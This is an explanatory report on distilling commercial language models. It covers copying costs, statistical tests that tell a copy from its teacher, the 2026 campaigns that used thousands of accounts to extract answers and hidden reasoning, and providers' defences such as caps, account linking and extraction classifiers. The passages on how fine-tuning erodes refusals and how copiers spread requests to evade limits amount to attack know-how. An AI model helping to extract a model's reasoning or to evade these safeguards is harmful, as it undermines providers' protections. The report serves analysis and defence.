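The money ran out before three of the teachers had finished, and the number of usable explanations per teacher ranged from 111 to 2,044. Students with more explanations generally did better, but a teacher's accuracy at diagnosis did not predict how well its student did. Because the budget partly decided how many explanations each teacher wrote, the study can't fully separate the effect of the teacher's quality from that of the amount of data.

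The best student scored 0.780 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same base model scored 0.868 when trained only on the correct diagnoses, without explanations. It had 8,000 labelled records, while each student had 2,400, which may account for part of the gap. XGBoost, a conventional method that combines many decision trees, scored 0.904. An organisation that already has thousands of correct answers may therefore gain little accuracy from paying to use a teacher model, although Sun and colleagues' students also gave evidence for their diagnoses.

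Some specialisms need no training. *D-Skill* (2026) compared a teacher's attempts at 99 spreadsheet tasks with a cheaper model's attempts, and turned the lessons into written instructions for the cheaper model. This cost $3.28 and closed 83 per cent of the gap between the two. The instructions add slightly to the cost of each task because the model has to process them every time.

### Imitating one person's writing

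Copying a person's writing style takes little data. *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation* (Iofinova, Jovanovic and Alistarh, 2025) describes models that learned to imitate a person's emails from about 75 examples, after a few hours of training on a $1,200 graphics card. Human judges rated more than half of the imitations as genuine, even when told to be suspicious. Iofinova and colleagues worry mainly about fraud, since stolen or public emails could supply the examples.

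Copying a literary style costs somewhat more. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of 30 authors, one author at a time, at a median cost of $81 per author, including the generation of 100,000 words. Readers compared passages by the models with imitations by writers trained on leading creative-writing courses. Expert readers strongly preferred the human versions when ChatGPT worked only from a prompt. After fine-tuning, they had an estimated 74 per cent chance of choosing the AI passage for style and 58 per cent for quality. The passages were at most 450 words long, so the result may not extend to a whole novel.

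### What headline prices leave out

The largest cost left out of an adapter's price is usually that of training the base model. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) reports that training an open model with 8 billion weights took 15 trillion tokens and 3.7 × 10^23 operations, about 170,000 times as many operations as the insurance team's final run. At the same speed and rent, that training would cost about $1.8 million, although a large, well-run cluster would probably be more efficient. The team pays none of this because somebody else published the weights, so an adapter's price is no guide to the cost of building the same ability from scratch.

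Headline prices also tend to leave out staff time, failed runs and data the project already had. Sun and colleagues' figure of 115 yuan, for example, doesn't include the cost of building the simulator that supplied the correct diagnoses. The dispute over DeepSeek's stated training cost is partly about similar omissions.

### What a cheap specialist can lose

A low price may also leave out the cost of safety work. Developers train most chat models to refuse dangerous requests, and later fine-tuning can weaken those refusals even when nobody intends it to. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, found in their own tests that fine-tuning on entirely harmless examples could compromise a model's safety training. One likely reason is that a narrow dataset, such as the insurance team's 5,000 helpful replies, has no examples that reinforce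 the student's old refusals.

The change can instead make a model refuse reasonable requests. Li and colleagues found that a defence's effect depended on the model's design and earlier safety training, so a good result on one base model is weak evidence that the defence will work on another. They also found that protection applied at one stage, such as before fine-tuning, rarely worked against attacks at another.

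Copying a commercial model's answers won't restore these protections, because some of them are not part of the model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, the service automatically passes many cybersecurity and biology questions to less capable models. A student model trained on the answers lacks such a system unless its operator builds one.

Anyone deploying a specialist should therefore test its refusals after training, however harmless the training data looks. With an adapter, the operator can easily compare refusals by asking the base model the same questions with the adapter switched on and off. Having someone read 300 of these responses at the same pace and wage as before would cost the insurance team about $400.

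## Testing how close a copy is

People usually judge a copy by how closely its answers match the teacher's in meaning. But two answers can mean nearly the same thing and still differ in layout, caution or small errors that reveal which model wrote them. Hasan therefore proposed a stricter test in May 2026, borrowed from cryptography, where researchers define security by how well an attacker can tell two things apart.

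### The hidden-bit game

The test is a game between a referee and a tester, which is usually a program. The referee flips a coin and, depending on the result, connects the tester to the teacher or the student. The coin's result is the hidden bit. The tester sends prompts, receives answers from that one model, and guesses which model it is. If P is the probability of a correct guess, the tester's distinguishing advantage is:

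advantage = |P − ½|

An advantage of 0 means the tester does no better than chance, and 0.5 means it is always right. The formula takes the absolute value because a tester that is always wrong has also found the difference, and reversing its guesses would make them all right.

A tester with more prompts or more computing power may succeed where a weaker one fails, so the definition includes limits on both. A student passes at level ε (a small number chosen in advance) if no tester within those limits has an advantage above ε on a stated range of prompts. Researchers can't try every possible tester, so they report the largest advantage among those they tried, and an untried tester might do better.

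Hasan's main testers were classifiers, small language models trained to label answers as the teacher's or the student's. Each classifier then labelled answers to new prompts, half from the teacher and half from the student. A classifier that is right 60 per cent of the time has an advantage of 0.10 over guessing.

Some classifiers received only part of the material, as a control. One received only the prompts. Both models answered the same prompts, so this classifier should be right about half the time, and a higher score would mean the experimenter had labelled or divided the data incorrectly. Another received only the answers, which tests for habits that appear whatever the prompt, such as unusual length. A classifier that receives both can also detect an answer that doesn't suit its prompt, such as three paragraphs in reply to a request for one sentence.

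Hasan also used a pairwise judge, a language model that receives a prompt with both models' answers and picks one as the teacher's. Because such judges often favour an answer for its position, Hasan presented each pair in both orders and counted only the prompts where the judge picked the same answer both times.

### How close two small copies came

The teachers were Qwen and Llama models with 3 billion weights each, and the students were models from the same families with 0.5 billion and 1 billion weights. Hasan wrote 5,000 probe prompts in ten categories, including coding, summaries, conflicting instructions and questions with typing errors. The students' adapters trained on the teachers' answers to 4,000 of the prompts, and the other 1,000 were for testing.

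To measure how similar the answers were in meaning, Hasan used a separate model to turn each answer into a list of numbers, then calculated how closely the teacher's and student's lists pointed in the same direction. A score of 1 means they pointed in exactly the same direction.

| Measure | Student before training | Student with adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, similarity of meaning | 0.788 | 0.862 |
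| Llama, similarity of meaning | 0.814 | 0.874 |
| Qwen, advantage of best classifier | 0.278 | 0.098 |
| Llama, advantage of best classifier | 0.157 | 0.045 |
| Qwen, advantage of pairwise judge | 0.158 | 0.081 |

The adapters made both students more like their teachers on every measure, but at least one tester could still tell each student from its teacher. On Llama, a classifier built on the language model RoBERTa was the most accurate before the adapter was trained, at 65.7 per cent, and fell to 49.9 per cent afterwards. Anyone using only that classifier would have concluded that the copy was perfect, but another, built on the smaller DistilBERT, was still right 54.5 per cent of the time.

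The pairwise result is weaker than it looks. After training, the judge was consistent on only 53.4 per cent of prompts, while random guessing would be consistent on half. If the test used all 1,000 prompts, the judge's accuracy of 58.1 per cent is based on about 534 of them. Given the margin of error for a sample of that size, the advantage could be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.12.

The judge found the remaining differences clearest in prompts about style and format, prompts with errors or noise, technical questions and coding, and its accuracy was close to chance on safety questions. But when Hasan broke down a classifier's results by category, the classifier identified Qwen's copy most easily on safety questions. These breakdowns rest on few examples, with 60 to 120 test prompts per category, and the judge was probably consistent on about half of those. With so few, random guessing would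 produce an apparent advantage of 0.05 to 0.07 on average.

Agreement on refusals improved least with more training. The Qwen student and its teacher agreed on whether to refuse or give a guarded answer for 86.1 per cent of prompts with 500 training answers, and 87.6 per cent with 4,000. The similarity in meaning between their responses rose much faster, and the first 500 training answers produced about three-fifths of the total gain.

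Hasan tried to reduce the number of answers a copier needs by choosing prompts carefully, but the copy was no closer than with random prompts. Hasan trained a first student on 500 answers, found the prompts where it differed most from the teacher, and collected the teacher's answers to those. At 4,000 answers, this gave a similarity of 0.860, against 0.863 for prompts picked at random in proportion to their category. Choosing the prompts with the largest differences within each category gave 0.862. Neither method helped, probably because the largest differences come from odd prompts, which teach the student little about ordinary ones.

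### From one prompt to a hundred

An advantage of 0.081 is hard to notice in a single answer but easy to detect over many. Suppose a customer can use two unlabelled services, one running the Qwen teacher and the other its copy. To tell them apart, the customer sends both the same prompts, asks the judge to pick the teacher's answer each time, and concludes that the service picked more often is the teacher.

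The judge is right on a single prompt with probability p = 0.5 + 0.081 = 0.581. For the majority to be right 95 per cent of the time, the number of prompts has to be about:

n ≈ 1.645² × p(1 − p) / advantage² = 2.71 × 0.243 / 0.00656 ≈ 100

The figure 1.645 comes from the normal distribution, in which 95 per cent of results lie above a point 1.645 standard deviations below the average. With 101 prompts, an odd number so that there can be no tie, the judge would get about 59 right on average and at least 51 right in 95 per cent of trials. Before training, when the advantage was 0.158, 25 prompts would have been enough.

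The judge gives inconsistent verdicts on nearly half of the prompts, so the customer would have to send about 190 to get 101 usable results.

The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent, meaning that a mistake on one does not make a mistake on another more likely. This is nearly true of prompts drawn separately from a wide range, but not of rewordings of a single question, because a judge that is wrong about one version will probably be wrong about the others. If the prompts came in groups of five rewordings, with a correlation of 0.5 between results in the same group, the customer would need three times as many prompts. Hasan generated the probe prompts from templates, and some are paraphrases of each other, so 100 prompts from a few templates would give less than 95 per cent accuracy.

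### Does a copy gain ability or only manner?

Testers who compare two models with similar styles might miss a large difference in what the models know. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) found this with early copies of ChatGPT in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They retrained GPT-2 and Llama models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from conversations that people had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which, and rated about 70 per cent of the best copy's answers as equal or better.

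Tests with checkable answers gave a very different result. The copies did no better than their base models at general knowledge, factual questions or programming, and sometimes did worse. When asked to compare two methods of reinforcement learning, one copy structured its answer as ChatGPT had, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but its explanation was completely wrong.

The researchers measured style separately. When ChatGPT's answer contained a list, the Llama base model's answer also contained one in 13 per cent of cases, and the most heavily trained copy's answer did in 81 per cent. When ChatGPT answered the same prompt a second time, its new answer also contained a list in 83 per cent of cases, so the copy had almost reached the highest score that could be expected.

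Copying worked much better when it was limited to a narrow task. Gudibande and colleagues also trained models on 6,000 short factual questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of Natural Questions, a public test.

| Model | Base model's score | After broad conversations | After narrow questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 7 billion weights | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| Llama, 13 billion weights | 20 | 15 | 27 |
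| ChatGPT, for comparison | 31 | – | – |

The larger model closed almost two-thirds of the gap to ChatGPT on this one kind of question. The researchers found that a larger base model raised scores far more than extra conversations did, and they thought that fine-tuning mostly helps a model use what it already knows. Someone copying a model today can start from a much better base model than any available in 2023.

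The conversations also made the copies less likely to produce abusive text, because ChatGPT often declined requests for it and the copies learned to do the same. A broad copy may therefore pick up some of its teacher's caution.

Two versions of a student model can also have nearly the same average score for predicting text but differ in how often they prefer a false statement. In *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) adjusted small students of GPT-2 to make them more truthful and more sensitive to ethical norms. The students' scores for these qualities improved by between 1.6 and 8.6 per cent, while a standard measure of text prediction worsened by at most 1.6 per cent.

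### Copying how a model uses tools

Manner and ability are also hard to separate in agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. Every agent that cancels a flight has to use the cancellation tool, so two agents will share that step even if neither learned from the other. *When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead counts optional steps, such as looking up a booking again before changing it. It combines these counts with measures of the agents' habits in ordering steps and reusing results to give a single similarity score.

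They tested the score by training an adapter for a 14-billion-weight Qwen model on 200 recorded tasks by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's similarity to Claude rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while its similarity to DeepSeek's R1, which played no part in the training, fell from 0.64 to 0.59. On a cruder measure, which compared all the tool calls, its similarity to Claude rose by 0.23 and its similarity to R1 by 0.20. The model had probably become better at the tasks, and so more like any competent agent. Without R1 as a control, the 0.23 rise would have looked like strong evidence of copying.

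Yang and colleagues also compared commercial models and found that Moonshot's Kimi-K2 scored 82.7 per cent for similarity to Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost as high as the 83.0 per cent scored by Anthropic's own Opus 4.1. This is a reason to suspect copying, though resemblance alone does not prove where a model came from.

An agent can adopt a teacher model's habits without succeeding more often. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) examined a coding model trained on the recorded work of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The student used all of its teacher's types of action. It shared 20.4 per cent of the teacher's detailed patterns of tool use in successful attempts and 19.3 per cent in failed ones. That difference of about one percentage point is weak evidence for the paper's suggestion that imitation might help the student succeed.

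### What reasoning traces changed

Early copies trained mostly on short answers, but copiers and open projects have since turned to much longer reasoning traces. *Lecture 7* of the online textbook RLHF Book puts the Alpaca dataset of 2023 at about 10 million tokens for 52,000 prompts, and OpenThoughts 3, an open reasoning dataset from 2025, at about 10 billion tokens for 1.2 million prompts. The average example is roughly 200 tokens in Alpaca and more than 8,000 in OpenThoughts 3.

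A trace also breaks a difficult problem into smaller steps, whereas a bare answer gives the student a result it may have no way of working out. A good base model may already be able to do most of these steps, and training then teaches it when to use each one and when to check its work. Morris and colleagues' results with tiny adapters are consistent with this.

DeepSeek trained small Qwen and Llama models on R1's reasoning traces with plain supervised fine-tuning, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026). The full trace seems to matter. In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, O'Shei (2026) describes an OpenAI experiment in which students trained on exact traces did better at coding and security tasks than students trained on summaries.

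The ability still doesn't spread far beyond what the traces cover. Yang and colleagues wanted to include some of DeepSeek's small Qwen students in their study of agents, but these had trained only on reasoning and completed too few of the customer-service tasks to be worth analysing. The 2023 result still gives good reason to distrust a copy trained on short, general conversations, but the claim that copies learn only style is out of date.

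### How much copying explains rivals' progress

American laboratories argue that Chinese competitors rely heavily on distillation to keep up. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic says overseas laboratories have used it "extensively" to keep pace with US companies, and accuses the Chinese company Zhipu of copying the cybersecurity skills of leading American models. In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026), OpenAI describes an operation to extract its models' hidden reasoning and warns that such material can help others reproduce a model's capabilities.

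The behaviour of one copier supports this view. According to Anthropic, when a new Claude model came out during a campaign by the Chinese company MiniMax, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours, apparently because it wanted the newest model's answers.

Nathan Lambert, who works on the open Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, thinks the effect is smaller. He replied to Anthropic's accusations the day they appeared, in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects). Anthropic had attributed about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, which Lambert considers too few to noticeably affect a large model. He takes the 3.4 million exchanges by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax more seriously. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, together they would total 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in one of the datasets used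 to fine-tune Olmo 3.

That estimate also raises the projected cost of copying on this scale. The earlier budget for 16 million answers assumed 500 tokens each and came to $192,000 with Opus 5.5 as the teacher. If all of Lambert's 150 to 400 billion tokens were output at the same price, copying would cost $3 million to $8 million. The real figure would be lower because long agent sessions contain a lot of input, which is cheaper.

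Even so, Lambert would not call distillation "a crucial factor" in what these laboratories' models can do after fine-tuning, mainly because the best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning. In this training, another model's answers can't replace the student's own attempts, which take most of the computing power to generate. Teacher answers are also hard to use well, and researchers have often seen a student get worse after training on them.

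Published training recipes are consistent with this. According to a 2026 survey by Interconnects, Zhipu trained GLM-5 first on examples and then in separate rounds of reinforcement learning for reasoning, agent tasks and general use. Moonshot also trained Kimi K2.5 on examples before using reinforcement learning. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert argues that a rival's traces help most when a laboratory enters a new subject and needs examples to start from. He expects their share of the final performance to keep shrinking. Open projects have also found that the strongest available model is often not the best teacher, which weakens the assumption that copiers depend on the newest American models.

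Measuring that share is difficult because the teacher's influence can be indirect. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* gives the example of a developer who uses a GPT model's answers to train a small program that converts PDF files to text, cleans a large collection of documents with it, and trains a new model on the result. It is unclear whether the new model counts as a copy of GPT. Distillation is also common among American companies. Elon Musk said in court that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's technology.

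Both sides have an interest in the answer, because the laboratories sell the models that others copy, while Lambert builds open models and worries that new rules against distillation would harm them. The laboratories' records show how much rivals collected, but not how much it improved the rivals' models. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the collected answers, which the accused companies are best placed to do. Until that is done, Lambert's account of the final stages of training is more convincing. It is compatible with the laboratories' narrower claim that copying can give a rival a quick start in a sensitive subject such as cybersecurity.

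### A short test procedure

The studies above suggest a test that a small team can run in a few days.

1. Write down what the copy is for, and choose prompts that cover it. Set the test prompts aside before training, along with any rewordings of them. Otherwise the student will have practised on the test.
2. Collect answers from the student, its base model, and an unrelated model of similar ability. Collect two sets from the teacher, because the match between them is the best score a copy could reasonably reach.
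3. Train several different classifiers to tell the teacher from the student, including one that sees only prompts and one that sees only answers. Pick the best, then measure its advantage again on fresh prompts. The highest of several scores is partly luck.
4. If a language model acts as a pairwise judge, show it each pair in both orders and report how often it was consistent as well as how often it was right.
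5. Test ability with questions that have checkable answers, and count refusals separately. Approval from readers is a poor substitute unless they know the subject well enough to spot a confident mistake.
6. Give results for each category with a margin of error. To detect an advantage of 0.08 with any confidence, a category needs at least 100 independent prompts.

An owner who can see the teacher's internal probabilities can also measure how likely the teacher would have been to write the student's answers. *ResOPD* (2026) tracked this during training on mathematics. The average fell from about 0.66 to 0.52 bits per token, which means the student's text became more likely under the teacher's probabilities. Bland or repetitive text can score well too, so the owner also needs a separate test of the student's ability.

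Many errors come from comparing models under different conditions. A commercial service may add hidden instructions to every prompt, and a classifier can learn to recognise the effect of those instructions instead of the model. The provider may also update its model while the team is collecting answers. The student is then trained on one version of the teacher and compared with another, which makes the copy look worse than it is.

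## Limiting how many answers can be collected

A copier who wants to train on a commercial model's answers has to collect them first, and the provider can set a usage limit on each account. The service keeps a running total of the account's requests and refuses or delays any request that would take the total over a cap. The total falls as time passes.

A provider can limit requests, tokens or both, over a minute, a day or a month. The cap usually also depends on the account's tier, so a company that has paid its bills for a year can send far more than a new customer. These limits mostly exist to stop a few heavy users from overloading the servers, and a limit that does this well may do little against copying. For example, a limit of 50 requests a minute allows 72,000 a day. At that rate, the insurance team could collect its 6,250 replies in about two hours.

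### Comparing a cap with what a copy needs

To judge a cap, compare it with the number of answers the copier wants:

D = N / (a × c)

D is the number of days the collection takes, N is the number of answers, a is the number of accounts, and c is the number of answers each account can get in a day. The table applies this to a copier with one account and the three collections from the earlier budget. One column assumes a cap of 1,000 requests a day, and the other a cap of 1 million answer tokens a day.

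| Collection | Days under the request cap | Days under the token cap |
|---|---|---|
| 6,250 insurance replies of 300 tokens | 6 | 2 |
| 250,000 worked answers of 2,000 tokens | 250 | 500 |
| 16 million answers of 500 tokens | 16,000 | 8,000 |

With one account, the largest collection would take more than 20 years under either cap, while the insurance team would finish within a week. To make the team's collection take a year, the provider would have to allow only 17 requests a day, which is too few for an honest insurance office that drafts 50 letters a day.

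*StolenLoRA* (Wang, Teng and colleagues, 2025) provides another benchmark, a budget of 10,000 queries for copying an image classifier that its owner had specialised with a rank-4 adapter. The researchers repeated the attack on five classifiers, for birds, flowers, food, indoor scenes and everyday objects. The copier needs to know only the names of the categories. A language model writes descriptions of suitable pictures, an image generator draws them, and the copier trains a new adapter on the pictures and the original classifier's labels for them.

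Wang and colleagues scored each copy by dividing its accuracy by the original's. The best copies scored between 86 and 97 per cent when they used the same base model as the original, and between 49 and 76 per cent when they used a different one. The paper's results table shows that the top score, 96.6 per cent, applies only to copies with the same base model, although the abstract suggests that it also applies to those with different ones. An operator may therefore make its adapter harder to copy by keeping its choice of base model secret.

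With 10,000 queries, this method produced much better copies than an older one, which starts with no pictures and has to learn to generate useful ones. The older method's copies never scored above about 3 per cent. Attacks of that kind can need tens of millions of queries, so a 10,000-query cap would have stopped them. A provider that bases its cap on known attacks has to recheck it as methods improve.

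The number of queries also understates how much training data the copier has. In one version of the attack, the copier queries the original classifier only when its own model doesn't recognise a picture as what the generator was asked to draw. With different base models, this raised the score on all five tasks, by between 1.5 and 14 percentage points.

The 10,000 figure doesn't transfer directly to language models, because a classifier's answer is a single label, while a language model's can be hundreds of tokens long. But it is close to the 5,000 prompts in Hasan's study and the insurance team's 6,250. Several thousand answers is a reasonable estimate of what a narrow copy needs, and a cap that a business customer would accept will allow that many within days or weeks.

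### How the 2026 campaigns spread their requests

Large campaigns need far more answers than one account can collect, so they use many accounts. In its February report, Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

16,000,000 / 24,000 ≈ 667 exchanges per account

Under a cap of 1,000 requests a day, 24,000 accounts could collect 16 million answers in 16 hours. If Anthropic had lowered the cap to 100 a day, which many honest businesses would find too low, the same accounts would have needed about a week. The campaigns probably lasted much longer than that. Over just one month, the average of 667 exchanges per account comes to about 22 a day, which a programmer can easily use in a morning.

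The number of exchanges per account differed widely between the companies. Moonshot made 3.4 million exchanges through what Anthropic calls "hundreds" of accounts. That implies fewer than 1,000 accounts, so Moonshot must have averaged more than 3,400 exchanges per account, at least five times the overall average. Even that many would not stand out on a business account over a few months.

Later reports describe bigger campaigns. Anthropic told two US senators in a letter that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts between April and June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* (2026). In September, Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories, including Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Xiaomi, of running such campaigns. The largest figure from that report, 151 million exchanges in one Alibaba operation, comes second-hand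 from a machine-written news summary, ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). That total may include some of the exchanges covered by the letter. Google has reported a much smaller campaign against its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

Each account was used most lightly in OpenAI's case from the summer of 2026. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI noticed low-level activity on 1 July, then saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. It had counted 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when it says it fully disrupted the operation.

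| Campaign | Exchanges or requests | Accounts or users | Average for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February report | 150,000 | not stated | – |
| Moonshot, February report | 3.4 million | hundreds | over 3,400 |
| MiniMax, February report | 13 million | not stated | – |
| Alibaba, April to June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 1,152 |
| Alibaba, September report | 151 million | not stated | – |
| Campaign against Gemini | over 100,000 | not stated | – |
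| Campaign against OpenAI, 24–25 July | 16,000 | 4,000 | 4 |

The users in OpenAI's case each sent an average of two suspicious prompts a day. No usable cap could have stopped them. OpenAI found them by looking for a shared pattern. The 16,000 prompts were attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning, and OpenAI has not published how many succeeded.

OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but says it is unclear whether all of the activity was connected. Johnson notes that OpenAI published no technical evidence for the attribution and declined to share more "for security reasons". There is a case for secrecy, because details of how a provider identifies copiers would help copiers avoid detection, but outsiders are left with only OpenAI's word. Johnson asked Moonshot for comment and reported no reply.

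The joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, also from September 2026, names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (another name for Zhipu). The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They say the requests arrive through ordinary accounts, cloud providers and a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations". If a provider blocks one route, the copiers' software switches to another. The companies also save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers.

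The advisory makes stronger claims than its published evidence supports. It calls distillation the "critical core" of these companies' AI development, but gives no measurements of how much their models gained. Some of its dates are also hard to reconcile. For example, it lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek had used by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic did not release Sonnet 4.5 until September 2025. Its description of how requests reach the services is more convincing, because it matches what Anthropic and OpenAI have reported.

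China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations on 9 September. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the ministry said the accusations lacked factual and legal grounds and called distillation a widely used, neutral technique. The agencies object to its use without permission, through accounts that hide who the customer is.

### Treating many accounts as one customer

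A cap can slow a large campaign if the provider works out which accounts belong together and applies one cap to the whole group. Anthropic found that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, had identical patterns of use and sent requests at coordinated times. None of these signs is proof on its own, since colleagues may share a company card, but several together make it more likely that one operator runs the accounts.

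If the provider links all 24,000 accounts and limits the group to 10,000 requests a day, collecting 16 million answers would take 1,600 days, more than four years. But if it finds and bans only 90 per cent of the accounts, the other 2,400 can finish in a week by sending 1,000 requests a day each. The provider therefore has to link almost all the accounts, or keep finding new ones faster than the copier can open them.

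Identity checks make accounts harder to open. Anthropic has tightened its checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it says copiers exploited most often. OpenAI began limiting the number of paid accounts per device and payment card around 2 November, according to *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Copiers can get round a limit on cards by using stolen ones, which ClawBeat lists among their tools.

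Resellers are harder to deal with because they also have ordinary customers. One network described in Anthropic's February report ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with unrelated ones. Since 20 November, OpenAI has required businesses that resell direct access to its models to apply for approval. The rule doesn't cover companies that only build a model into their own apps, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026).

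Providers also ban accounts. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI bans thousands to tens of thousands a week, in a campaign that grew sharply over the summer. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts for distillation, some less than two hours after an attack began. These totals are weak evidence that bans work, because copiers can open new accounts. In Anthropic's February cases, replacement accounts appeared within hours, according to Just Security.

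It is more useful to know how many answers an account collects before the provider bans it. Suppose each account gets 50 answers an hour and a replacement costs $5. The price is only an assumption, but it shows why speed matters:

| Time before a ban | Answers per account | Accounts needed for 16 million answers | Cost of accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 8,400 | 1,905 | $9,500 |
| One day | 1,200 | 13,333 | $67,000 |
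| Two hours | 100 | 160,000 | $800,000 |

With Opus 5.5 as the teacher, the answers would cost $192,000. The accounts would cost about four times that amount at two hours, but only 5 per cent of it at one week.

A lower cap for new accounts helps because an account will have collected fewer answers by the time it is banned. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to watch for new accounts that immediately use as much as they are allowed, and for subscriptions with far more use than their price suggests. A single-user subscription that is busy day and night is probably being used by several people or a program. Neither sign would have revealed the users in OpenAI's case, because each of them sent so little.

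Some collection happens without fraudulent accounts. ClawBeat's summary describes copiers who bought other people's transcripts from resellers, and laboratories that silently passed their own customers' requests to Claude. A copier who buys transcripts never contacts the provider, so this collection can be limited only at the reseller.

### Finding the pattern in the prompts

Prompts may reveal a connection between accounts when the account details don't. Anthropic gives an example prompt, based on ones it has seen, that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give "complete and transparent reasoning". Thousands of honest customers might write something similar, so the evidence is many variations of it from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

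A classifier can look for attempts to collect answers for training by grouping prompts with similar wording or structure and counting the accounts that use each group. It can also check whether the prompts cover a skill systematically, as a training set would, or unevenly, as prompts from real work do. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic found tasks that had Claude grade answers against a written marking scheme. A laboratory can use such grades as scores in reinforcement learning, so it gains from Claude's judgement even if it never trains on Claude's writing.

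Other classifiers examine one request at a time. Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, and 许 reports that it wrongly flags less than 0.1 per cent of legitimate requests. Even at that rate, most flags can be wrong if extraction attempts are rare.

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are extraction attempts, and its classifier detects 90 per cent of them with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent:

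| | Extraction attempts | Legitimate requests |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged | 90 | about 1,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,090 flags, or about 8 per cent, are correct. Half would be correct if the false-positive rate fell to about 0.009 per cent, or if the service received about 1,100 extraction attempts per million requests. The number of attempts is not public and probably varies a great deal from day to day. During a campaign like the one against OpenAI, a much larger share of the flags would be correct.

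A provider can reasonably block a request on evidence this weak, since the customer loses one answer if the decision is wrong. Banning the account requires stronger evidence, such as several flags on the same account.

Suppose the million requests come from 10,000 accounts that send 100 each, and 25 of those accounts each make four extraction attempts, like the average user in OpenAI's case. The provider reviews any account with at least three flags. If flags are independent, the provider will catch about 24 of the 25. An ordinary account has about a 1 in 6,500 chance of collecting three false flags, so only one or two of the other 9,975 will reach the threshold. About 94 per cent of the accounts under review would therefore be accounts that had attempted extraction.

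In practice, false flags aren't independent. A researcher who studies how models explain their reasoning may trigger the classifier every day. If ten such accounts are among the 10,000, the share of correct flags falls from 94 per cent to about two-thirds. Copiers can also spread their attempts across more accounts. With one attempt per account, the three-flag rule would catch almost nobody unless the provider had already linked the accounts.

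### Shared warnings and penalties for repeat attempts

A copier who splits the work among three providers gets three sets of caps, and each provider sees only a third of the requests. Anthropic therefore shares technical indicators, such as signs of a known account network, with other laboratories, cloud providers and authorities. Partners who had seen the same behaviour on their own services sometimes helped Anthropic confirm who was responsible. OpenAI reported the weakness behind its summer case to the Frontier Model Forum and says other companies' models have it too.

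OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing such information through the Forum by April 2026, according to Claw Times, which cites Bloomberg. The Slop News adds that the companies are unsure how much competition law lets them share. Their uncertainty is reasonable, because rivals that agree on which customers to refuse could use the agreement to keep out a competitor.

Sharing also matters because a copier can move to another provider. 许 reports that Anthropic has urged other developers to build similar defences for this reason. A copier may lose little by moving, since the strongest model is often not the best teacher.

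Anthropic now sets stricter usage limits for accounts that repeatedly try to extract reasoning. Since 24 September 2026, it has also charged for requests that a safeguard blocks, if that safeguard's false-positive rate is below 0.1 per cent. Before that, an attacker could keep rewording a request until one version got through, and pay only for that version.

The charge is a stronger deterrent when requests are longer. If it covers only input tokens, at Opus 5.5's price of $4 per million, 100,000 blocked requests of 500 tokens each would cost $200. At 100,000 tokens each, as in long agent sessions, they would cost $40,000. An honest customer who sends 100,000 short requests might pay about 20 cents for the 100 that the classifier wrongly blocks, and would probably care more about not getting those answers.

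Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new methods have made the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers "10 to 100 times lower", according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). The figure reflects all the defences together, including changes to what Claude's answers reveal, so it doesn't show how much the account controls contributed. Anthropic also can't count extraction that it failed to detect.

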